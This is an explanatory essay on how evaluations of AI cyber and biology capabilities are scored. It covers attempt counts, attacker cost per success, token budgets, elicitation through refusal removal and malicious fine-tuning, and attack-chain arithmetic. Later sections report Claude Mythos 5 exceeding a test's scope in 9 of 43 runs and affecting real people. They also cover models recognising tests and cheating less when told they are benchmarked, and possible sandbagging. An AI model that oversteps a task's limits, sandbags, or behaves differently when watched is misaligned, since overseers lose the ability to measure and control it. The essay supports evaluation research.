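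Later reports rely more on averages. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives pass@1 on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks in which the model must reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6. In a separate post on ExploitBench, Anthropic reported both the highest tier a model reached in three trials and the mean over all trials. The September figures for Mythos 5.1 are mostly means, counts and shares of trials. Anthropic's account of those tests doesn't explain why it moved away from pass@30. One likely reason is that pass@30 could show little further improvement once models solved nearly every task at least once.

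Some of the newest scores are published without the number of attempts. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, two cyber tests, and refers readers to the system card for the method. The SRE-Bench results for Astra are more informative on this point because they include both the first attempt and the best of four.

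Practice in biology is less uniform, even within one system card. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic took the best of five scores for Opus 4.6, 0.79 and 0.90, against a cutoff of 0.80 for showing that the model had the ability. On SecureBio's virology questions, it reported a mean. It also tested several versions of the model from different stages of training and reported the highest score for each automated biology test. Its reason was to estimate "the capabilities ceiling", which concerns the model rather than any attacker. The threshold being assessed was about helping people with basic technical backgrounds. They may not be able to tell the best of five plans from the worst, so a mean would have been at least as relevant.

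For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports 0.81 and 0.87 on the same two virology tasks, but doesn't say whether these are again the best of five. If they are, the model is about level with Opus 4.6, but if they are averages, it has improved more than the figures suggest. OpenAI also reports a percentage for each of the four biology tests relevant to Astra's High level. It adjusts these for refusals but doesn't give the number of attempts per question.

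In automated AI research, a best score is often easier to justify. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 30 trials of each test and mostly reported the maximum. In one task, the model had to speed up a piece of low-level code. Its best result with the standard software was a 190-fold speedup, well over the 100-fold threshold. A developer automating its own research can also run the task 30 times, time the results and keep the fastest.

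Anthropic used an average when it wanted to know whether the model could do ordinary engineering work reliably. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems over ten trials, just below the threshold of 22.5. Counting every problem it solved at least once in those trials could only have raised the score, and two more problems would have put it above the threshold.

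## What an attack costs and when the test stops

An attacker who can fail as often as he likes still has to pay for every attempt. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report this as the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs c dollars on average and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so

expected cost per success = c / p

A 5% success rate therefore means $2 per success if each attempt costs ten cents, and $2,000 if each costs $100. Irregular gives two examples from its own cyber challenges, which it ran on what was then a leading model:

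| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeded more than twice as often on the second challenge, but a success there cost over four times as much. Someone who saw only the success rates would probably conclude that the model could do neither task. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a success costs a manageable sum, however low the success rate. It found that most system cards gave success rates with little or no cost analysis. One exception, an update to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, reported the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

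The expected cost is an average, so an attacker who spends $224 on the first challenge, enough for about 59 runs, has a 64% chance of at least one success. For a 95% chance he needs about 175 runs, or $667.

The estimate may also rest on very few successes. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce a rate of about 4.16%. If the figure came from that, it is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.1% to 21%, and so with an expected cost from about $38,000 down to $190.

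### Why a successful run costs less than the average

In the second example, a successful run cost less than a fifth of the average. A run ends as soon as the model reaches the goal, while a failing run continues to add cost until it hits a limit. Irregular set the limit at 100 steps for the first challenge and 1,000 for the second, which partly explains why runs at the second cost so much more. About 96% of runs at the second challenge failed, so the average of $40.18 mostly reflects the cost of failed runs.

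An attacker doesn't have to use the same limit. Suppose every success on the second challenge came before the model had spent $10. An attacker who stopped each run at $10 would lose no successes, and his expected cost would fall from $965 to about $238. But if some successes came after that point, stopping at $10 would lose them. Evaluators could help readers judge this by publishing the cost of each successful run.

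Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured this trade-off on the Cybench hacking exercises. They ran each of 39 exercises three times and counted any run that went over a spending cap as a failure. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, succeeded in 86.4% of runs with a cap of $2.10. When they replayed the same runs with a cap of $0.80, the figure was 76.1%. Under the lower cap, each success cost about 34 cents. The higher cap added about 12 successful runs at roughly $1.50 each. (Kassianik and colleagues report a higher cost per solve, because they divide the cost of all three rounds by the number of exercises solved in an average round.)

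The lower cap suits the criminal, who can spend the money he saves on an easier target. The state team would keep paying.

A low cost per success can also result from refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve of any model in the comparison, although it solved only 9.4% of the exercises. It refused in 106 of 117 runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing. The low figure would be no use to an attacker who needed help with an exercise that Sol kept refusing.

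### Run limits as assumptions about a budget

Every evaluation has to stop at some limit, which may be a number of steps, a sum of money, or a number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and that developers charge for). Anyone who reads the score as an attacker's chance of success assumes the attacker would stop at the same limit.

Some common limits imply very small budgets. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran the models on a simulated network with a limit of 100 million tokens. A full run of that length cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. At those rates, 2.5 million tokens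 would cost about $2 with Opus 4.6 and three cents with V4-Pro. The price per token varies with the kind of work, so the short tasks may have cost several times more, but few attackers would give up even then. (Cheap tokens don't guarantee a cheap attack, however. V4-Pro got less far into the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the frontier.)

Irregular recommends basing the limit on what the relevant attackers can afford, with a margin in case they have better tools than the evaluator. For the criminal with a few thousand dollars, that might mean hundreds of short runs or a few dozen long ones. To cover the state team, evaluators would have to spend far more on each task, and they probably can't do that for every task in a large set.

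#### What "never solved" means

Irregular accepts that a model that never solves a task may really be unable to solve it. It asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, both on running the model and on giving it tools or human help. Failure after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after $2.

The amount spent on failed runs gives a rough lower bound on the cost of a success. Suppose an evaluator pays for n runs at c dollars each, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were above about 3/n, there would have been at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below 3/n, and that the expected cost per success is above cn/3, a third of the money spent. Spending $10,000 without a success suggests that a success costs at least $3,300 on average, while spending $2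 without one gives a lower bound of only 67 cents.

This bound applies only to runs of the same length with the same agent. A model that always fails in short runs may succeed in a longer one, and an attacker may build a better agent.

### How much more a model can do with a larger budget

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how far an attacker could improve an agent with a budget of eight hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, which they priced at under $36. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, and 36 exercises from InterCode CTF, a benchmark drawn from a hacking competition for high school students. With a standard agent and up to 20 rounds of commands per run, the model solved an average of 58% of the exercises on a single attempt.

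Wei and colleagues tried five ways of raising that score without help from a person or a stronger model:

- making more attempts
- allowing more rounds of commands in each attempt
- having the model revise its instructions after each failure
- training the model further on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

The budget was enough to raise performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 81%. Revising the instructions worked best.

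Part of this gain comes from counting several attempts instead of one. Wei and colleagues think this is appropriate when the attacker can reset or copy the target, such as a program on his own computer. A live system may lock accounts or block addresses after a few failures, so they allow only one attempt there. The attacker then has to improve the agent beforehand, through training or a better workflow, and both take a lot of computing before they help. Small computing budgets are therefore most dangerous when the attacker can retry.

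Training could help attackers who get only one attempt while hurting those who can retry many times. When Wei and colleagues trained the model for ten passes over 33 successful runs, it became more likely to solve a practice exercise on the first attempt. But its answers became less varied, so it did worse when it had many attempts. An evaluator who reported only pass@1 would see an improvement, although an attacker with unlimited retries would be better off with the version trained for fewer passes.

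Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score levels off, and that they show it has. Their model is now old and their exercises were easy, but later work on much stronger models supports this advice.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests run with a range of token budgets. On the institute's short cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the budget. About 8% of the tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some of those took up to 50 million. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may hide much of what the current one can do.

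AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to be most like a complete attack. For example, AISI estimates that its 32-step company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Thirty million tokens would cost about $26 at the rate for Opus 4.6, though the models that finished may have been more expensive. If the test had stopped at 10 million tokens, no model would have completed the attack, and a reader could easily have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

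The token limit also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI estimates the longest cyber task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. AISI's earlier estimate that this task length doubles every 4.7 months used the lower limit.

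More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual token budget. Kassianik and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked agents to investigate a past intrusion from security logs. Doubling the spending cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, token limits probably matter less in biology, where the useful feedback comes from a laboratory. How much equipment, material and time the attacker has is likely to matter more there, and tests run on a computer don't measure that.

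### Where the cost of an attack misleads

Irregular designed its measure for attackers who aim at many systems, can retry, lose little when they fail and need only an occasional success. The criminal fits that description well, but the state team may get only one attempt. On Irregular's first challenge, that team would have a 1.7% chance of success, and the average cost of $224 per success would be irrelevant. Irregular says that in such cases a high probability of success within a few attempts may matter more than cost.

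Even for the criminal, tokens may be a small part of the cost. If each failed attempt at the first challenge also forces him to replace $50 worth of accounts and rented servers, the expected cost per success rises from $224 to about $3,100, almost all of it from the failures. Irregular acknowledges that tests often miss such costs. It adds that an attacker who has already invested in good tools may pay less per attempt than the evaluator did, while one who can't reproduce the evaluator's software will pay more.

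Prices also fall. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and $50 a year later, with no change in the model's ability. It suggests that evaluators repeat their tests regularly, or publish token counts next to dollar figures so that readers can apply current prices.

### AISI's hardest network

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on a simulated network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also broke in without human help in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure problem. According to Constantin, AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models.

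Constantin also gives the costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Because no completed run failed, there are no failures to pay for, and the expected cost per success is simply the average cost of a run. (The median may be somewhat lower than that average if a few runs took much longer than the others.)

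With a success rate this high, an attacker with one attempt is almost as likely to succeed as an attacker with thousands. Either could expect to succeed for a few hundred dollars under the same conditions as the models in the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two conditions, besides the disabled safeguards, that were unusually favourable: no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

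Because the safeguards were off, $168 is the price for someone who has already got past them. This could be a thief with a copy of the model's weights, an insider at OpenAI or a user with a very effective jailbreak. The thief would pay for his own hardware instead of paying OpenAI's prices. An ordinary customer would also have to pay to defeat the safeguards, including for new accounts whenever OpenAI closed the old ones. That extra cost would disappear if an open-weight model reached the same level. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on its cyber tests, but it cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

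The setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A real attacker with that access might be an employee or someone who had bought a stolen login, and the $168 doesn't include the price of the login. Attackers sometimes get a head start for free. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same system. RAND warns that agents could do the same to real systems whose owners had not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack.

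A test without defenders fits an attack on a company that has no monitoring, or one where nobody reads the alerts. RAND recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders. To see how much they could change the result, suppose a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing GPT-6.2 Astra and shutting it out. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would escape detection about 45% of the time. The criminal could start again on a similar network, and his expected cost would rise only from $168 to about $260, because detected runs end early. The state team can't move to another network, so its chance of success would fall from near certainty to about 45%. A faster model would help it more than a cheaper one. At the pace of the fastest run, its chance would be about 76%.

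## Elicitation: how hard the evaluator tries

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with the model's safeguards off. With them on, the model might have refused to attack the network and scored zero. Switching off safeguards is one part of elicitation, the work an evaluator does to bring out a model's full ability. Elicitation also includes careful prompting, tools, agent software and further training.

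Elicitation can greatly change a result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an early cyber benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws in one category. Other researchers then gave the same model better agent software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

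### Four levels of effort

Evaluators can work at roughly four levels. Each usually takes more skill, money or access than the one before.

1. Plain prompting. The evaluator types requests into the released model and accepts its refusals, as an ordinary user with a chat window would.
2. Tools and agent software. The model can now run commands, look things up and correct its mistakes. A paying customer with some programming skill can usually arrange this too.
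3. A version trained not to refuse. Developers make one for testing, and it stands in for an attacker who has found a way past the refusals.
4. Further training on the dangerous task. This generally requires the weights, so it represents a thief, or anyone at all if the developer has published them.

Suppose a hypothetical model attempts a set of hacking exercises that it can't do without a computer, so that plain prompting is useless.

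| Version tested | Score | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Released model with agent software | 10% | An ordinary customer |
| Version trained not to refuse, with the same software | 35% | Someone with a reliable jailbreak |
| Version with further training on hacking | 60% | A thief of the weights, or any user of an open model |

The released model's 10% score depends on both its skill and the strength of its safeguards. If refusals are unrelated to difficulty, the model must be refusing about 71% of the time and succeeding at 35% of the rest. A jailbreak that always worked would raise its score to 35% without making it more skilled.

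GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4% overall in the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, though it seems to have succeeded in all 11 runs in which it didn't refuse. The exercises it accepted may have been easy, but the overall score is clearly a poor guide to what someone could do with a version that never refused.

The right level of elicitation depends on how the attacker is likely to get the model. Anthropic reasoned in 2025 that the danger behind its weapons threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely usable jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft. The 35% score is the most relevant to that threat model, and the 60% score to the state team, which might steal the weights and has specialists to train them.

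### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Anyone who downloads an open model can work at all four levels, and its developer can't withdraw it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI studied this problem before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which describes a model before anyone has modified it.

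OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. Part of the training removed the model's refusals, and the rest gave it practice at relevant tasks with suitable tools. OpenAI left out automated AI research because gpt-oss was far from the High level there and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

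The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Such an attacker would be a well-funded group of machine learning experts, far more capable than the criminal who scans small firms, though a state could spend more.

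OpenAI compared the result with its closed model o3, which it had judged below the High level, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper estimate of what someone could get from o3 with a jailbreak.

In biology, the training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat an approximate expert baseline of 20%. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the others. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points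 higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the training raised scores on professional-level hacking exercises slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. OpenAI tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security knowledge, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches.

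Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries to reach a 75% pass@k on the professional exercises. They thought that many tries might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one who had to stay hidden on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused and rarely found anything useful online. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, which probably left attackers less to gain. Wei and colleagues got much larger improvements from an older model on easier exercises, partly by allowing more attempts.

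OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from open models but did not substantially advance what they could do. This contributed to its decision to release the model. The study supports the comparison with other open models better than it supports the claim that gpt-oss was below the High level. OpenAI didn't give the other open models the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated them. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so the bias works against the conclusion that it adds little. But if OpenAI didn't elicit the full ability of gpt-oss, the model was closer to the High level than it appeared. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge their limited training data and simple agent software. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually push open models to a dangerous level.

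### What developers have promised

Anthropic's first safety policy set the evaluator's effort as a share of the model's training cost. Anthropic (2023) placed a model in the next safety level if it already had a dangerous ability, or could acquire one through further work costing less than 1% of what it cost to train. That work included the best prompting, tools, software and training techniques that Anthropic knew of. The company wanted to know what someone could do with a stolen model, and it thought 1% was almost certainly enough to train away refusals.

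An elicitation budget set as a percentage of training cost grows with the developer's spending. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 1% is $1 million, within the range OpenAI assumed for its gpt-oss attacker. For a $1 billion model, 1% is $10 million, even if the attacker who steals it is no richer.

Anthropic also wanted a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests were meant to give a warning at 100. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase, so a model just under the warning level, at 99 units, would next be tested at 396, still below 600.

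In October 2024, Anthropic dropped both numbers. According to the changelog in its current policy, evaluators now had to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and informally estimate how further training and research would affect the results. Anthropic had found that specific methods could become outdated, and it didn't think the science of evaluation was mature enough to say exactly how large the buffer should be.

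That month Anthropic also disclosed lapses under the old policy. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. Missing techniques matter less when a model is far below a threshold, but if the tests are the main evidence of that distance, weak elicitation makes it look larger than it is.

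By May 2025 a more detailed rule required Anthropic to show that researchers with enough resources to represent "realistic attackers" could not get sufficiently useful results from a model. Because it had to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, Anthropic had to test versions without safety training. It also had to consider what attackers could gain from agent software, further training and expert prompting. When it looked ahead to better techniques, Anthropic considered only those that a moderately resourced group could use without large custom infrastructure or confidential information, so its forecasts fit a criminal much better than a state team.

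Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has no separate rule on elicitation. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to describe its evidence in Risk Reports. This wording makes it easier for Anthropic to adapt its methods, but it doesn't specify an attacker that outsiders could use as a reference point to judge whether the effort was enough.

Other developers' commitments also refer to the attacker. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available agent software, to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get from the model. Developers who sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk. In both cases, it is hard to know what the attackers can do.

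In its April 2026 framework, Google instead assumes that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than Google puts into assessing risk, so it wants its evaluations to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups to try significantly harder than it does. That is plausible, since a leading AI company has a strong commercial incentive to get as much research as possible out of its own models.

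### Can evaluators outperform attackers?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue that evaluators have to be better than attackers at misusing a model, not just as good. If a developer says a model is safe because its evaluators tried to misuse it and failed, that argument works only if no attacker will find something the evaluators missed. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators are probably better than amateurs. Evaluators may not be better than a state, and they can't easily check, because a state's real abilities are secret.

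The requirement is harder to meet when there are many attackers. If 300 groups each have an independent 1% chance of getting more out of a model than its evaluators did, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. If that group publishes its technique, everyone else can use it. Attackers can also keep trying for as long as they have access to the model, whereas in 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish its comprehensive testing and reach a decision within about a month.

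Evaluators have some advantages over ordinary customers because they can use versions of a model without safety training and train them further on dangerous tasks. But as Barnett and Thiergart point out, someone who steals the weights can do nearly as much. The same is true of anyone using an open model.

Attackers can also take risks that evaluators should not. AISI used to give its agents internet access in cyber tests, as a real attacker would have. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring. Internet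 access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. These precautions are sensible, but they may lower scores below what an attacker with open internet access could achieve. The effect would probably have been small for gpt-oss, which didn't try to browse in 74% of hacking runs and found useful information online in only 4%. It may be larger for newer models.

Google's conservatism, like the cautious thresholds Goemans and colleagues suggest, is one answer to Barnett and Thiergart, but it is hard to decide how much to allow for attackers' extra effort. An allowance of ten percentage points would have more than covered the gains from the extra methods OpenAI tried on gpt-oss in cybersecurity, but GPT-4 Turbo improved by 66 points with better software. Barnett and Thiergart think future models may depend less on specialised software, because developers will train them to work as agents from the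 start. If so, the gap between an average evaluator's results and an excellent one's should shrink. They call this prediction very uncertain. The gpt-oss results are consistent with it but come from a single model.

Evaluators also need to outperform only the attackers who would gain from using the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that sophisticated attackers may not bother with a model that is worse than their own staff, unless it lets them automate attacks on a new scale. This point becomes weaker as models improve, since more attackers will then find the effort worthwhile. Their argument is therefore strongest against using a low score to dismiss the risk from states, or from an open model that many groups will modify, and weaker against narrower claims, such as that novices can't do much with a closed model.

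A developer can get some evidence of whether its staff outperform outsiders by comparing them with participants in bug bounty programmes, who are paid to report jailbreaks. Anthropic wants its internal testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its own programmes. This comparison tests safeguards rather than the model's underlying ability, and serious criminals may not take part.

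### When the model suspects a test

A low score could mean that the model lacked the ability, that the evaluator failed to bring it out, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. If the hypothetical model scored 35% while deliberately failing a third of its runs, it would score about 53% by trying every time. High scores are less of a problem, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can.

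Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, so the figure may not apply to tests of hacking or biology. But an exercise in which a model must find a secret string on an isolated network is not well disguised either.

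Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic has tried to measure whether it does by examining the model's internal activity and scoring each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test appears to have affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A model that became more careful and one that hid its abilities could get the same score.

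*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives an idea of how large the effect can be. On a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than dangerous abilities. It is still evidence that a recent model can behave differently when it believes it is being tested, which is a precondition for sandbagging, but it doesn't show that any model has deliberately failed a dangerous capability evaluation.

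A model that holds back during evaluations will have a score that understates the danger only if it holds back less often in real attacks. It might also hold back when it mistakes a criminal's request for a test. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use as well as during evaluations.

Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading the model's written reasoning, which may mention the test or a plan to fail. This method may become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's report, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. If a model's reasoning reveals less about its intentions, evaluators will find it harder to tell whether it can't do a task or won't.

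Evaluators can also check whether a model is holding back by training it further on the task, which rewards it for succeeding. If it was holding back, its score may rise sharply after a little training. The gpt-oss cybersecurity score hardly changed, which is weak evidence that the model had not been holding back much. Barnett and Thiergart think this approach might work for known kinds of software flaw, where people can supply examples. It fails for abilities that no human has, because evaluators have no examples to train on.

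## Combining scores across the steps of an attack

Even thorough elicitation usually leaves evaluators with separate scores for separate parts of an attack, and someone has to combine them. An attack chain is the sequence of steps that must all succeed for an attack to cause harm. An intruder may have to get into a network, take over more machines and reach one particular system, and he achieves nothing if he fails at any of these. His chance of completing the chain is

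P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the chance that the first step succeeds, p₂ is the chance that the second succeeds given that the first has, and so on.

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at four of an attack's five steps and 5% of the time at the fifth. Its average score is 73%, but it completes the whole chain only about 3% of the time. The effect of an improvement depends heavily on where it comes:

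| Change to the model | Average score | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3.3% |
| One easy step rises to 100% | 75% | 3.6% |
| All four easy steps rise to 100% | 81% | 5% |
| The hard step rises to 50% | 82% | 33% |

Raising the success rate on one easy step to 100% multiplies the chance of completing the attack by 1.1, while raising the rate on the hard step to 50% multiplies it by ten. The last two models in the table have almost the same average score, but one is more than six times as likely as the other to complete the attack.

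Some steps can be completed by any one of several routes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intruder who can get into a network either by deceiving an employee or through a software flaw. Such a step fails only if every route fails, so with two independent routes whose chances of success are a and b, the step's chance of success is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This is the pass@k formula with a different chance for each attempt. If the hard step in the earlier example had three independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the attacker would get past it 14% of the time and complete the chain 9% of the time. An evaluator who had tested only one route would report a 3% chance of completing the chain. But three routes would be little better than one if they all required the same skill and the attacker lacked it.

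### Which attacker each combination fits

The product, 3%, applies to a model working alone or a novice who depends on it at every step. A group that can reliably do the four easy steps itself has a 5% chance of success, which is the model's score on the hardest step. The state team is probably closer to the second case. However, the step that is hardest for the model may not be the one the group needs help with. If its specialists can do everything except one step that the model completes 90% of the time, their chance with the model's help is about 90%.

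Gekker and colleagues thought an average over sub-tasks was a suitable measure of the risk from a model that helps a person with particular steps. In this example, the average of 73% measures that risk only for someone who needs help with exactly one step and is equally likely to be stuck on any of the five. If evaluators publish a score for each step, readers can do the calculation for whichever attacker they have in mind.

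The number of attempts matters within a chain too. An attacker who can save his progress and try the hard step twenty times gets past it 64% of the time, which raises his chance of completing the chain from 3% to 42%. If he loses his only materials when a step fails, his chance stays at 3%.

Results on AISI's company network, The Last Ones, show how an average can hide a difference between models. In spring 2026 results collected by Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview each completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished the network in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. If the averages come from these same runs, Mythos Preview's four failed runs averaged only seven steps, while GPT-5.5's eight averaged 19 or 20. However, Mythos Preview's average may come from an earlier evaluation, in which it finished 3 of 10 runs. With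 only ten runs each, chance could also explain the difference in completions.

### When multiplying goes wrong

The product is exact only if each step's probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Tests usually measure steps separately, and multiplying those scores can greatly underestimate the chance of completing the attack. Suppose half the groups attempting a five-step attack are skilled, with a 90% chance of success at every step, and the other half have a 10% chance. Tested separately, each step has an overall success rate of 50%, and multiplying the five rates gives 3%, but about 30% of the groups would finish, almost all of them skilled. Anterola and colleagues avoid part of this problem in biology by proposing separate estimates for each level of attacker skill.

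Testing the steps separately can also make the product too high. An evaluator testing only the fourth step will normally start the model from a correct result for the third step. A real attacker has to continue from his own work, which may contain a mistake he hasn't noticed.

Anterola and colleagues compared the two methods and got very different results. They multiplied estimates by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for eight steps of a ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The product was 8.4%. Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs on a simulated network, which puts the chance at about 60%, seven times as high. Part of the gap may arise because the step estimates describe an attack with a different aim on a smaller firm. The simulated network also has a fixed way in, but even if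 getting in were certain, the product would rise only to 14%. Anterola and colleagues leave the disagreement unresolved and use the 60% in their later calculations.

An end-to-end test avoids multiplying scores across steps, which is a good reason to prefer one where it exists. Its result still applies only to attackers whose circumstances resemble those in the test.

### From a chance of success to expected harm

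Anterola and colleagues compare how companies word their thresholds and look for a common measure behind them. For misuse they choose expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack and then add up:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The first product is for a world with the AI model, and the second is for a world without it.

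As in Murray and colleagues' similar formula, a capability score mainly helps estimate the chance of success, here P₁. P₀ has to come from evidence about attackers without the model, and h depends mostly on the victims. N₁ depends on how many people want to attack and can get hold of the model. It may also depend on capability, since a model that runs attacks by itself could let one person launch thousands, but a success rate isn't enough to estimate how many attacks that person would launch.

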